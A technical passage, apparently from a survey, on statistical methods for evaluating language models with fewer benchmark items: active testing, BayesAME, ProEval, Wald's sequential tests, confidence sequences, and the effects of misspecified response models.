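Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after every few labels, which takes too much computation with a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. They tested Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. Compared with random sampling, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32%, about the same reduction as using 47% more random labels. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate was good enough to guide tests of a 70-billion-parameter target.

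Most benchmarks already have labels, so any savings must come from running the target model on fewer items. Berrada and colleagues also tested this case. Active testing beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. They also compared weighting with an estimator that uses only the surrogate's predictions. Weighting was more reliable because a crude surrogate only makes the weighted estimate noisier, while its errors directly affect an estimate based on its predictions.

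Active testing failed in one setting, when the larger Llama model was both surrogate and target on a set of film-review sentences. Wrong labels caused the failure. Of the 136 sentences on which the target had the highest loss, 67% were mislabeled. A confident surrogate probably gives a mislabeled sentence a tiny chance of selection, so if it is selected, its large loss gets a large weight. Removing these sentences solved the problem, and the smaller surrogate had worked well even with them. Benchmark items with wrong answer keys could distort any weighted estimate in the same way.

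*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with free-form answers, and does so without training a surrogate. Neyman allocation is a rule from survey sampling that draws more samples from groups whose results vary more.

### Factorized active querying

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use corrected predictions in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Their method, factorized active querying, fits a response model with several abilities to the reference models' answers, then updates its estimates of the target model's abilities after each answer. Early in the test, it mostly selects questions whose answers should most reduce the uncertainty about the benchmark score. Later it shifts to drawing questions with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Every question always has at least a small chance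 of selection, which the correction requires.

They collected the answers of 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, used the older half as reference models and tested the method on the newer half. One question bank was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,000 questions, and the other combined five benchmarks for a total of 9,500 questions. With complete reference data, the method gave confidence intervals as narrow as those from four to five times as many random questions. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, 1,500 chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as 7,515 random ones. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, and this rate didn't vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

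Much of the reduction in questions came from fairly simple information. The best of the simpler methods predicted answers from little more than each question's past pass rate, yet it matched random sampling with about twice as many questions. Wu and colleagues also tried a version with the same response model that went through the questions in a fixed order and decided whether to run or skip each one. It gave wider intervals than the full method when few questions could be run, but matched or beat it when more could be run.

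The method also needs many past answers. With only 0.1% of them available, its advantage over simpler methods was small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had no past answers for fitting the response model and used the text of the questions to transfer what it had learned on MMLU-Pro. Its chosen questions were then worth at most 1.32 times as many random questions. The guarantee on the intervals holds only for large samples, and the smallest budget on MMLU-Pro was about 300 questions.

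The original method could waste effort by drawing the same question twice. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) prevented these repeats in *Pro-Active Inference* and tested the new version on eight datasets. It beat the run-or-skip approach in most settings, but adapting made the estimates less efficient in some comparisons with uniform sampling and other simple methods. One difficulty is that the evaluator has little evidence at the start of the test about where the predictions go wrong.

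### The challenge from random samples

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, questioned whether choosing items carefully is worth the trouble. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could run fifty items per target model. In one experiment, the targets were a random quarter of the models. In the other, the targets were the top 30% and the reference models came from the bottom half, much as when an evaluator tests a new frontier model. The average errors in percentage points were:

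| Method | Targets like the references | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain pass rate | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression on the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random batteries, same regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the targets resembled the references, the simplest regression on random items beat the methods that chose items by clustering. Accuracy depended on learning how the sampled answers relate to the full score. That relationship no longer held on stronger models, and extra items hardly helped. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues later found better batteries than these random ones for models like the references, but as described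 earlier, their method also failed on much stronger models.

Only corrected predictions had a lower average error than the plain pass rate in both experiments. For each target model, Zhang and colleagues used its fifty answers to fit a regression that predicts its result on an item from the reference models' results on that item. They then applied the correction for a random sample. With stronger targets, this method had a lower error than the plain pass rate on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

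The gain was modest, though. The error fell by 30% for targets like the reference models and by 13% for stronger targets, whose results are harder to predict from those of earlier models. Correction reduces the variance by a share of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results, as long as the sample is a small part of the benchmark. A 30% smaller error therefore requires a correlation of about 0.7, and a 13% smaller one requires about 0.5.

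Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every method even when the targets resemble the references. A plain random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while the best regression had 2.7 with fifty. The claim does hold for stronger targets, at 3.1 points against 4.0. An evaluator of a frontier model who can run another fifty items should therefore probably just do that.

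### ProEval and the strength of the prior

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings from prediction alone. Its main version applies the Gaussian score model to single items, with means and covariances taken from the reference models' results. It runs the item that most reduces the variance of the predicted average. As usual under that model, that variance doesn't depend on the answers.

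Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main target, with a budget of 1% of each benchmark. The average errors in percentage points on three of the nine benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, ProEval's prior | Chosen items, ProEval's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| DICES (conversation safety) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

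ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer items than the alternatives to get within one point of the true score, and often needed only one or two. One or two answers barely test a model, so an estimate that accurate must come almost entirely from the prior, which means the new model scored about as well as similar models had. Each figure in the last column comes from a single deterministic selection on one target model, so some of the very small errors may be due to luck.

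The prior can also mislead. Huang and colleagues found that using dissimilar reference models could increase the error up to a hundredfold. To avoid this, they group models by their results on other benchmarks, use only references from the target's group, and give no estimate if the group has fewer than three models. They can't group a model with no past results, so they use all the references for it.

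The formulas have a more basic problem with frontier models. If every reference model failed an item, its estimated pass rate and variance are both zero. No answer can then change the prediction for that item, and even passing it adds nothing to the estimated score. A much better model is most likely to surprise the evaluator on these items.

### BayesAME

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, designed their method to avoid these failures and to answer Zhang and colleagues. BayesAME first sorts the items into groups on which the reference models have identical results. Two items belong together if exactly the same reference models passed them. The unknowns are the target model's underlying scores on the groups. Their prior is jointly normal, and for pass/fail items it works as follows:

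- The prior mean for a group is the share of reference models that passed its items.
- The prior covariance between two groups is α exp(−βd), where d is the share of reference models that passed one group and failed the other.

The method estimates α and β from the target model's answers. An item that every reference model failed keeps a positive variance, unlike in ProEval, so its prediction can rise when the target model passes similar items.

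Each answer is a noisy reading of its group's underlying score. After each answer, BayesAME updates the means and covariances with the same formulas as for thermometers. If nearly all items have their own group, the estimated score combines the results on the items run with predictions for the rest. Otherwise, BayesAME uses a version of the corrected prediction for a random sample.

To choose the next item, BayesAME maximises the expected information gain about the average score on the whole benchmark. The formula simplifies to

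gain = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the item's score and the benchmark average, given the items already run. An item with r = 0.5 would give 0.21 bits. The method therefore runs the item that best represents what is still unknown about the whole benchmark, which needn't be the one whose own result is most uncertain.

The correlation r depends only on the current covariances, and, as with the thermometers, these don't depend on the answers. So while α and β stay fixed, the answers can't change the order of the items, and an adaptive test has no advantage over a fixed one.

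Answers affect the order of items only when BayesAME re-estimates α and β, which it does every fifty items. All target models with the same references therefore get the same first fifty items, and an evaluator could run those items in parallel. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried a more realistic model of pass/fail answers, in which each answer could change the choice of the next item, but it needed approximations at every step and was less accurate.

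### Tests inside and beyond the reference range

The tests covered seven benchmarks, each with 44 to 448 models. Each test had ten target models. For tests inside the reference range, these were drawn at random. For tests beyond it, they were the ten best models, and the next-best 20% were left out of the references to create a gap. Besides pass/fail results, several benchmarks had continuous scores based on the probability a model gave to the right answer.

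The table gives the overall error with half of the available reference models. This measure multiplies the error at each test length by the length and adds up the results, so lower is better:

| Benchmark and score | Targets | BayesAME | BayesAME with random items | Random items, corrected predictions | Random items, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass/fail | Inside | 61.5 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 76.5 |
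| | Beyond | 68.9 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 81.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, pass/fail | Inside | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 40.2 |
| | Beyond | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 44.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability | Inside | 13.1 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 27.8 |
| | Beyond | 26.8 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, probability | Inside | 13.0 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 35.2 |
| | Beyond | 29.8 | 35.6 | 33.6 | 47.1 |

BayesAME beat the plain average in all 24 combinations of benchmark, score type and range. Corrected predictions on random items also beat the plain average in all 24, but BayesAME beat them in 23. Methods that relied on prediction alone did very badly beyond the reference range. On pass/fail GPQA, ProEval's error was 418, compared with 82 for the plain average. However, Cordero Encinar and colleagues ran ProEval without the rule that lets it decline to give an estimate.

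The measure used in these comparisons counts an error after 80% of the items eight times as much as the same error after 10%, which suits an evaluator who puts reliability before cost. It also heavily penalises ProEval, whose estimate may not match the true score even after every item has run. BayesAME also had the lowest errors across the range of test lengths on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but the totals in the table are little help in judging the error on a test of fifty items.

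An extension of BayesAME tests several target models together and uses the answers of one to predict those of another. For ten closely related models, it needed fewer items than testing each model separately to reach the same accuracy. For ten models drawn at random, it did slightly worse than separate testing. An evaluator comparing versions of one model could therefore use fewer items.

### How far the reply goes

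Cordero Encinar and colleagues show that an evaluator can beat the plain average on models stronger than the reference models, and they conclude that their results overturn the scepticism about choosing items. Zhang and colleagues had already found that corrected predictions can beat the plain average on such models, so the disagreement is about how much the choice of items adds.

Choosing the items helps when the reference results distinguish between them. Beyond the reference range, BayesAME's lead over the plain average on GPQA was 12.8, of which 9.1 came from using the statistical model with random items and 3.7 from choosing the items. On MMLU-Pro with probability scores, choosing the items contributed 4.3 of the 14.0 lead. Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the evaluator analyzes the answers.

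BayesAME draws items at random when too few of them can be distinguished by their reference results. It does this if the number of groups is more than ten below the number of items, because choosing items can then bias the estimate. This is why the figures for pass/fail MMLU-Pro are identical. Ten reference models can produce at most 1,024 different patterns of passes and fails, and even with hundreds of reference models, all the items that none of them passed share one pattern.

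Probability scores largely avoid these ties, but they aren't always available, and long agent tasks often end in only a pass or fail. With pass/fail scores and targets beyond the reference range, BayesAME fell back on random selection on four of the six benchmarks. On the other two, choosing the items reduced the overall error by 5% (GPQA) and 9% (BIG-Bench Hard).

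## When to stop, and how to test against a threshold

An evaluator can adapt the length of a test as well as the choice of items. If the evaluator adapts only the length, every model can get items from the same list in the same order, and its answers determine only where the test stops.

A precision rule stops the test once the estimate is accurate enough, for example when the posterior standard deviation of ability falls below 0.3. ATLAS uses this rule. With a standard normal prior and Rasch items of difficulty 0, a model of ability 0 reaches that precision after about 40 items. A model of ability 2 needs about 96, because the items are too easy for it.

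Under the Gaussian score model, a precision rule doesn't adapt, because the evaluator can work out the stopping point before the test. The same is nearly true of BayesAME.

A decision rule stops the test once the verdict is clear, which can save tests even under the Gaussian score model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's average over a suite exceeds 60%, and running two benchmarks leaves a standard error of 4 points on the predicted average. The evaluator can calculate this standard error in advance, but the predicted average depends on the scores. If it is 75%, the evaluator can stop after two benchmarks, but if it is 62%, two aren't enough to decide.

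### Wald's sequential test

The classic decision rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 50%, and the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong verdict when the true rate is 40% or 60%. The range between those rates is the indifference region, where the evaluator accepts either verdict.

After each item, the evaluator divides the probability of the answers so far if the pass rate were 60% by their probability if it were 40%. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2011) sets out Wald's thresholds for exams. With these thresholds, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19. A pass multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and a fail divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on how far passes lead fails. A lead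 of seven gives a ratio of 17.1 and a lead of eight gives 25.6, so the test stops when passes lead fails by eight or fails lead passes by eight.

A fixed sample needs about 65 items for 5% errors. Wald's approximation for the average length of the sequential test at a true rate of 60% is

(0.95 − 0.05) × ln 19 / (0.2 × ln 1.5) ≈ 33

where 0.2 is the average growth of the lead per item. If the true rate is 80%, the lead grows by 0.6 per item and the approximation gives about 12 items.

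The approximation assumes that the test can stop at a ratio of exactly 19. Because the lead has to be a whole number, the real averages are 37 and 13 items, but the error rate at 60% falls to 3.8%. A fixed sample would need about 76 items for that error rate, so the sequential test still uses about half as many.

| True pass rate | Average number of items | Chance of the verdict "below 50%" |
|---|---|---|
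| 80% | 13 | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 37 | 3.8% |
| 55% | 53 | 17% |
| 50% | 64 | 50% |

Experience with exams is similar. *Advanced Pass Fail Decisions* (Thompson, 2010) cites Kingsbury and Weiss's estimate that variable-length tests are typically 50% shorter with no loss of accuracy. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) ran Wald's test on data from an e-mail marketing trial and found that its average length was 2% to 14% above the theoretical minimum. Most of the excess came from error rates that differed from the nominal ones, as in the example, where 37 is 13% above 33.

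The two errors need not be equally likely. An evaluator of a dangerous capability might accept a 5% chance of flagging a weak model but only a 1% chance of clearing a strong one. The test would then flag a model once passes outnumber fails by eight, but clear it only once fails outnumber passes by twelve.

Most evaluators will want to cap the number of items, because 18% of tests run past 100 items when the true rate is 50%. But a cap undermines the test's error guarantees. Even a test that always uses 40 items gives the wrong verdict about 10% of the time at a true rate of 40% or 60%, so a sequential test capped at 40 can't keep both errors at 5%. Bartroff and colleagues found that capped exams which kept Wald's thresholds often had much higher error rates than intended. In their alternative, the evaluator sets the cap first, then uses simulation to find thresholds that keep the chance of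 failing a proficient candidate at the chosen level. Their method also compares the line with the current best estimate of ability instead of a second fixed value, because Wald's test is optimal only when the true ability lies exactly at an edge of the indifference region.

One kind of early stopping doesn't reduce accuracy. If the verdict depends on the majority of 65 items, the evaluator can stop at the 33rd pass, because the remaining items can't change the verdict. A model with an 80% pass rate reaches its 33rd pass after about 41 items.

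### Which items settle a threshold

When the question is whether ability exceeds a fixed line, the obvious items to use are those whose difficulty is at the line, whatever the model's ability. This is nearly right. In Wald's test with Rasch items, the expected evidence from an item is roughly

w × (chance that this model passes − chance that a model exactly at the line passes)

where w is the width of the indifference region in units of ability. The difference is largest when the item's difficulty is halfway between the line and the model's ability.

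The next table gives the average number of items needed at 5% error rates, ignoring rounding to whole items. The indifference region extends 0.4 units on either side of the line, which corresponds to the 40% and 60% pass rates above.

| Model's ability above the line | Items at the line | Items halfway | Items at the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
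| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Perfect placement would save at most two items here. If the model is close to the threshold, all three placements are nearly the same, and if it is far away, the test is short anyway. Stopping early saves much more, since a fixed-length test would use 65 items for every model. The evaluator can therefore largely fix the items in advance, as long as they are near the threshold. With items two units above the threshold, a model 0.4 above it would need about 69 items and a model 0.4 below it about 85, instead of 33.

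In the literature on exams, the best way to choose items depends on the stopping rule. Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, reports that Wald's test works best with items chosen for their information at the pass mark. He doesn't count such a test as truly adaptive, because the candidate's answers don't affect which items are chosen. The main alternative is to stop when a confidence interval for ability no longer contains the pass mark. This rule works best with items matched to the current ability estimate, because they shrink the interval fastest.

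Under the second rule, matching items to the model's ability saves few items when the model is close to the threshold. With an ordinary 90% interval and Rasch items, a typical test of a model one unit above the threshold would stop after about 11 matched items, or 14 items with difficulty at the threshold. For a model 0.4 units above, it would stop after about 68 matched items, or 70 at the threshold.

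Researchers haven't settled whether Wald's test or the interval rule is the better stopping rule. Thompson notes that one study favoured Wald's test but used items at the pass mark for both rules, which put the interval rule at a disadvantage. A later study was more favourable to the interval rule.

The choice of items matters more when there are several thresholds, because the early answers show which threshold the model is close to. Thompson recommends a broad measure of information at the start of such a test. The evaluator also has to place each threshold on the ability scale, which for exams takes a separate standard-setting study. A threshold such as "could meaningfully help a novice" has no obvious position on that scale.

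### Looking more than once

Many evaluators watch the score and stop when its 95% confidence interval looks good enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that the 95% coverage holds only if the evaluator chose the number of items in advance. Each look gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, and an evaluator who stops at the first striking result never collects the later items that might correct it. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval excludes the threshold is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as testing continues without limit.

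If the evaluator plans the looks in advance, applying a stricter standard at each one solves the problem. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach from clinical trials. With ten looks, each interval extends 2.56 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 30% wider. Matching the width of an ordinary interval then takes about 70% more items.

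With an anytime-valid method, the evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, without a schedule. The method produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each item. There is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for every possible score. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets on the answers at odds that would be fair if that score were the true one. The gambler for 50% might bet a fifth of their money on a pass each time, so a pass multiplies the money by 1.2 and a fail by 0.8. If the true score is 50%, these bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rules out a score once its gambler has $20, and the remaining scores form the interval. If the model's true score is 80%, this gambler needs about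 30 items to rule out 50%. With the best fixed stake, 60% of the money, the gambler would need about 16.

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator stop at any time, but it requires more items. For normally distributed data, one standard confidence sequence is at least 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so it takes about 2.4 times as many items to reach the same width. An evaluator who can plan ten looks at the data in advance should generally do that instead.

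Hsu and Shekhar combined confidence sequences with adaptive question selection, building on the response model that Wu and colleagues use in factorized active querying. In simulations with 500 questions, they counted how many questions it took to narrow the interval to widths between 5 and 15 percentage points. No selection rule was best throughout, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive. In one experiment, even when the methods were given the true chance of passing each question, the betting method did much worse with questions chosen to increase the winnings from its bets than with random ones.

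A rarely drawn question gets a large weight when it does come up, so the gamblers have to keep their stakes small in case they lose such a bet, and they rule out wrong scores more slowly. The practical comparison covered five kinds of simulated model, with only 16 runs for each. Hsu and Shekhar also tested only a grid of possible scores, a shortcut that doesn't strictly guarantee the 95%.

### What a Bayesian stopping rule promises

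A Bayesian evaluator can check the posterior after every item without changing how it is calculated. The posterior depends on the answers, not on why the evaluator stopped, provided the decision to stop depended only on those answers. In Wald's example, an evaluator who considers accuracies of 40% and 60% equally likely, and stops when either reaches a posterior probability of 95%, runs the same test as Wald. The test stops at a lead of eight, where the posterior probability is 96.2%, and 3.8% of the verdicts are wrong.

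That error rate is an average over the prior. If only one model in ten is really a 60% model, 26% of the "60%" verdicts will be wrong, because there are more weak models that can score well by luck. With a continuous prior, the rule also doesn't limit the error rate at any particular ability. A model just below the threshold will get the wrong verdict nearly half the time, however strict the required probability is. An evaluator who must guarantee an error rate for every model outside an indifference region needs Wald's test or an anytime-valid method.

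The response model can also make the posterior overconfident. *Bayesian Active Questionnaire Design for Cause-of-Death Assignment Using Verbal Autopsies* (2023) describes how interviews that stop once one cause of death is probable enough can stop too early if the probabilities are calculated by treating uncertain parameters as exact. A capability test carries the same risk if it treats item parameters estimated from a few dozen reference models as exact.

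A Bayesian can also choose the stopping point that minimizes expected cost. In Wald's example, with equal priors, that point is a lead of eight if a wrong verdict costs about 330 to 470 times as much as an item. At PaperBench's $475 per paper, a wrong verdict would have to cost roughly $160,000 to $220,000.

Finding this stopping point requires planning several items ahead. After the first pass, the verdict "60%" has a 40% chance of being wrong. A second pass would not change the verdict, and a fail would make the two rates equally likely, so the expected error after one more item is still 40%. An evaluator who looked only one item ahead would therefore see no value in continuing and would stop.

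### Savings on real models

Arviv and colleagues replayed the results of 206 models on a benchmark of 14,400 questions about images. Stopping once the 95% interval had narrowed to ±3 points used about 15% of the questions. Stopping at ±2.5 points used 20%, and stopping at ±1.5 points used about half.

Most of this saving doesn't require adaptation. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of questions, so an evaluator who wants ±2.5 points could choose a sample size in advance and come close. The decision rule adapts more. In another experiment, testing stopped early for models clearly below 60 points and otherwise continued until the interval was ±2 points. It used 30% of the questions, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the cost of reaching ±2 points at about 30% without any such rule, so the size of this saving is uncertain.)

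The number of questions needed to compare two models depends heavily on the gap between them. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, those more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs remained unresolved after every question had been used.

Stopping early saves few items when two models score close together, because the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Suppose that on 20% of the items, one model passes and the other fails. If the models are 5 points apart, an ordinary 95% interval for the difference typically excludes zero after about 300 items. If they are 1 point apart, it takes about 7,700 items, so most benchmarks would run out before a stopping rule could detect the difference.

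The evaluator can avoid some of this work by treating small differences as unimportant. Arviv and colleagues also tried stopping when the gap was clearly within 2 points, which greatly reduced the number of questions needed for nearly equal models. Pairs whose gap is close to 2 points are then the hard cases. When they tested whether a new model was at least 2 points better than an old one, with both drawn from the top 15, the method still used 63% of the questions on average.

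A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential test separated 76%. But the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many questions, so its higher rate isn't evidence that it uses questions more efficiently.

In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) apply a stopping rule to rankings of several models on tasks with continuous scores, such as summaries and translations. They keep the Rasch curve for the expected score μ and give the score a normal distribution with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k = 1 gives the variance of a pass/fail item. On their nine combinations of dataset and metric, k was typically about 0.1, so one score was about as informative as ten pass/fail results with the same expected score.

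One adaptive method keeps testing neighbours in the ranking until their order is known with 95% confidence. When a pair's order is still uncertain, it weighs the uncertainty about each model against the model's price, so it tends to test the cheaper one. In trials that ranked four held-out models at a time, with a budget equal to the cost of 20 items per model, the method put an average of about 87% of pairs in the same order as the full evaluation, compared with 81% for random items at the same cost. Giving every model as many items as the most-tested one raised this to 89%, but the adaptive method used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less.

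That saving comes partly from dividing items unevenly between models. The stopping rule would typically have needed 30 to 100 items per model, so the budget often ran out first. The orderings the method reported with confidence were right 99% of the time, but it declared 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% left unresolved by the full evaluation.

The method also doesn't correct for repeated looks at the data or for the number of pairs compared. Balkır and colleagues calculate that a 5% error rate per pair would give an 18% chance of at least one error among five equally good models. The 99% therefore doesn't measure how often the rule would wrongly declare equally good models different if the budget allowed testing to continue.

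## When the statistical model behind the selection is wrong

Two evaluators with different reference models may get quite different correlations between the same tests. In the Intel lab, by contrast, the covariances depend on the air and walls, so engineers using different thermometers should get about the same numbers.

Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general skill and a benchmark-specific part with a variance of 1. If the reference models range from tiny to huge, their general skill might have a variance of 9. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and each explains 81% of the variance in the other. Among frontier models, whose general skill might have a variance of only 1, the correlation is 0.5 and each benchmark explains 25%. The second benchmark is therefore nearly redundant after the first for the reference models, but not for the frontier models. *General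 Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a similar effect in human testing, where correlations between tests appear only when the items vary enough in difficulty to spread the population out.

The many near-copies on public leaderboards can also make calibration look more reliable than it is. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated MMLU on 1,000 leaderboard models, which comprised 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. Question difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of these models correlated at 0.992. But both halves contain much the same families, so this high correlation doesn't show whether the same questions would be hard for a model from a new family.

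### How many reference models calibration needs

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations with 25 to 1,000 reference models. The error in item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. For a Rasch item of average difficulty, 100 reference models with standard normal abilities give a standard error of about 0.22 on the difficulty, even if their abilities are known exactly. With 25 models it is 0.44. The errors are larger for an item three units harder, at 0.41 with 100 models and 0.82 with 25, because few reference models have abilities near its difficulty.

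*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimation tools that recent studies have used, across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Real collections of models often have both problems, since they tend to cluster by family and generation.

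No single number of reference models is always enough. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) got unstable predictions on the Open LLM Leaderboard with 25 reference models and reliable ones with about 100, while 25 were enough on MMLU. Bean and colleagues note that metabench's developers thought a response model would probably be poorly fitted even with about 300.

Choosing items requires more reference models than predicting a score does, because selection favours items whose discrimination is overestimated. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, all with difficulty 0 and a true discrimination of 1. With about 80 reference models, the standard error of each estimated discrimination is 0.3. The fifty items with the highest estimates will appear to have an average discrimination of 1.6. The information calculated from these estimates is 2.6 times the true amount, so the reported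 standard error for a model of ability 0 is 0.17 when it should be 0.28. Ability estimates are also pulled towards the items' difficulty, so a model with a true ability of 0.5 receives an estimate of about 0.3.

Finer scores can partly make up for a shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu also calibrated on the probability a model assigns to the right option, not just whether it chose that option. In one simulation with 100 pass/fail models, adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly smaller item errors than adding 100 more pass/fail models. How much this helps in practice depends on how noisy real probabilities are, which the simulation had to assume. Running the same model repeatedly can't replace adding models, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without showing how other models behave.

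### A strong model that fails easy items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 Rasch items, 200 at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The target model behaves like a model of ability 2, except that it always fails 40 of the easiest items, which require counting objects in a picture.

An adaptive test starts at difficulty 0, climbs as the model passes, and then stays among the hardest items. It almost never reaches the counting items, because a model of ability 2 should pass 98% of the easiest items and such an item gives only 7% as much information as a matched one. A long adaptive test and a long random one therefore settle on different abilities:

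| | Estimated ability | Easiest fifth passed | Hardest fifth passed | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive test | 2.0 | 98% | 50% | 81% |
| Random items | 1.7 | 98% | 43% | 77% |
| Actual results | – | 79% | 50% | 77% |

The consistency theorems for adaptive tests don't rule this out, because they assume the response model is right. When it is wrong, there is no true ability for the estimate to converge to. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) explains that the posterior instead concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions come closest to the real data. In this example, that value depends on which items the evaluator runs.

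The adaptive test also produces no evidence that the statistical model is wrong. If every item exactly matches the evaluated model's ability, a pass and a fail each have a probability of one half, so every pattern of answers is equally likely. A fail on an item that the evaluated model should pass 98% of the time would be surprising, but the selection rule doesn't favor such easy items.

The adaptive estimate is more useful for finding out whether the model can do the hardest tasks, because random items lower the estimate for a reason irrelevant to that question. But it could badly mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can work unsupervised.

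Current models do have failures like these. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on new questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated attempts at all the prompts in a group. Meanwhile, systems from some of the companies that make these models have produced major results in mathematics.

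The benchmark shows that models fail on some easy items, but not how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that a response model should treat it as a separate ability. The best models got every group right when allowed several attempts, so many of their failures are lapses. A Rasch model does not allow for lapses, since it predicts that a model seven units above an item's difficulty will fail it less than once in a thousand attempts.

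### How an optimal design can do worse than a random one

The same thing happens when fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, but a researcher choosing where to measure y believes the relationship is a straight line. If that were true, the most informative design would put half the measurements at each end. With that design, the fitted line approaches y = x, which has an average squared error of 1/30 over the range. Spreading the measurements evenly gives a line that approaches y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180, one-sixth as large.

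With few measurements, the optimal design still has lower total error than the even spread, because it fits its line more precisely. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, this advantage lasts up to about 24 measurements. Beyond that, the even spread has lower error, and the optimal design can't catch up however many measurements it adds at the ends. Similarly, an adaptive test with a poor response model can do better than randomly chosen items when the test is short but worse when it is longer, as happened on SafetyBench.

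Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. When they fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, the points chosen by the adaptive design gave worse predictions across the whole range than random points did. This bias disappeared when they fitted a quadratic or a cubic, grew with the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one, and shrank when they assumed noisier measurements. They found the same pattern in a simulated experiment on people's preferences with a nonlinear model.

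In the straight-line case, the best points don't depend on the answers, so a fixed design has the same bias as an adaptive one. A fixed battery of the most informative items is therefore at risk too. With pass/fail items, adapting adds a risk because a wrong estimate also determines what the evaluator runs next. Rainforth and colleagues warn that an adaptive design occasionally gets stuck repeating nearly the same measurement, because the posterior covers only uncertainty within the model, not whether the model itself is right.

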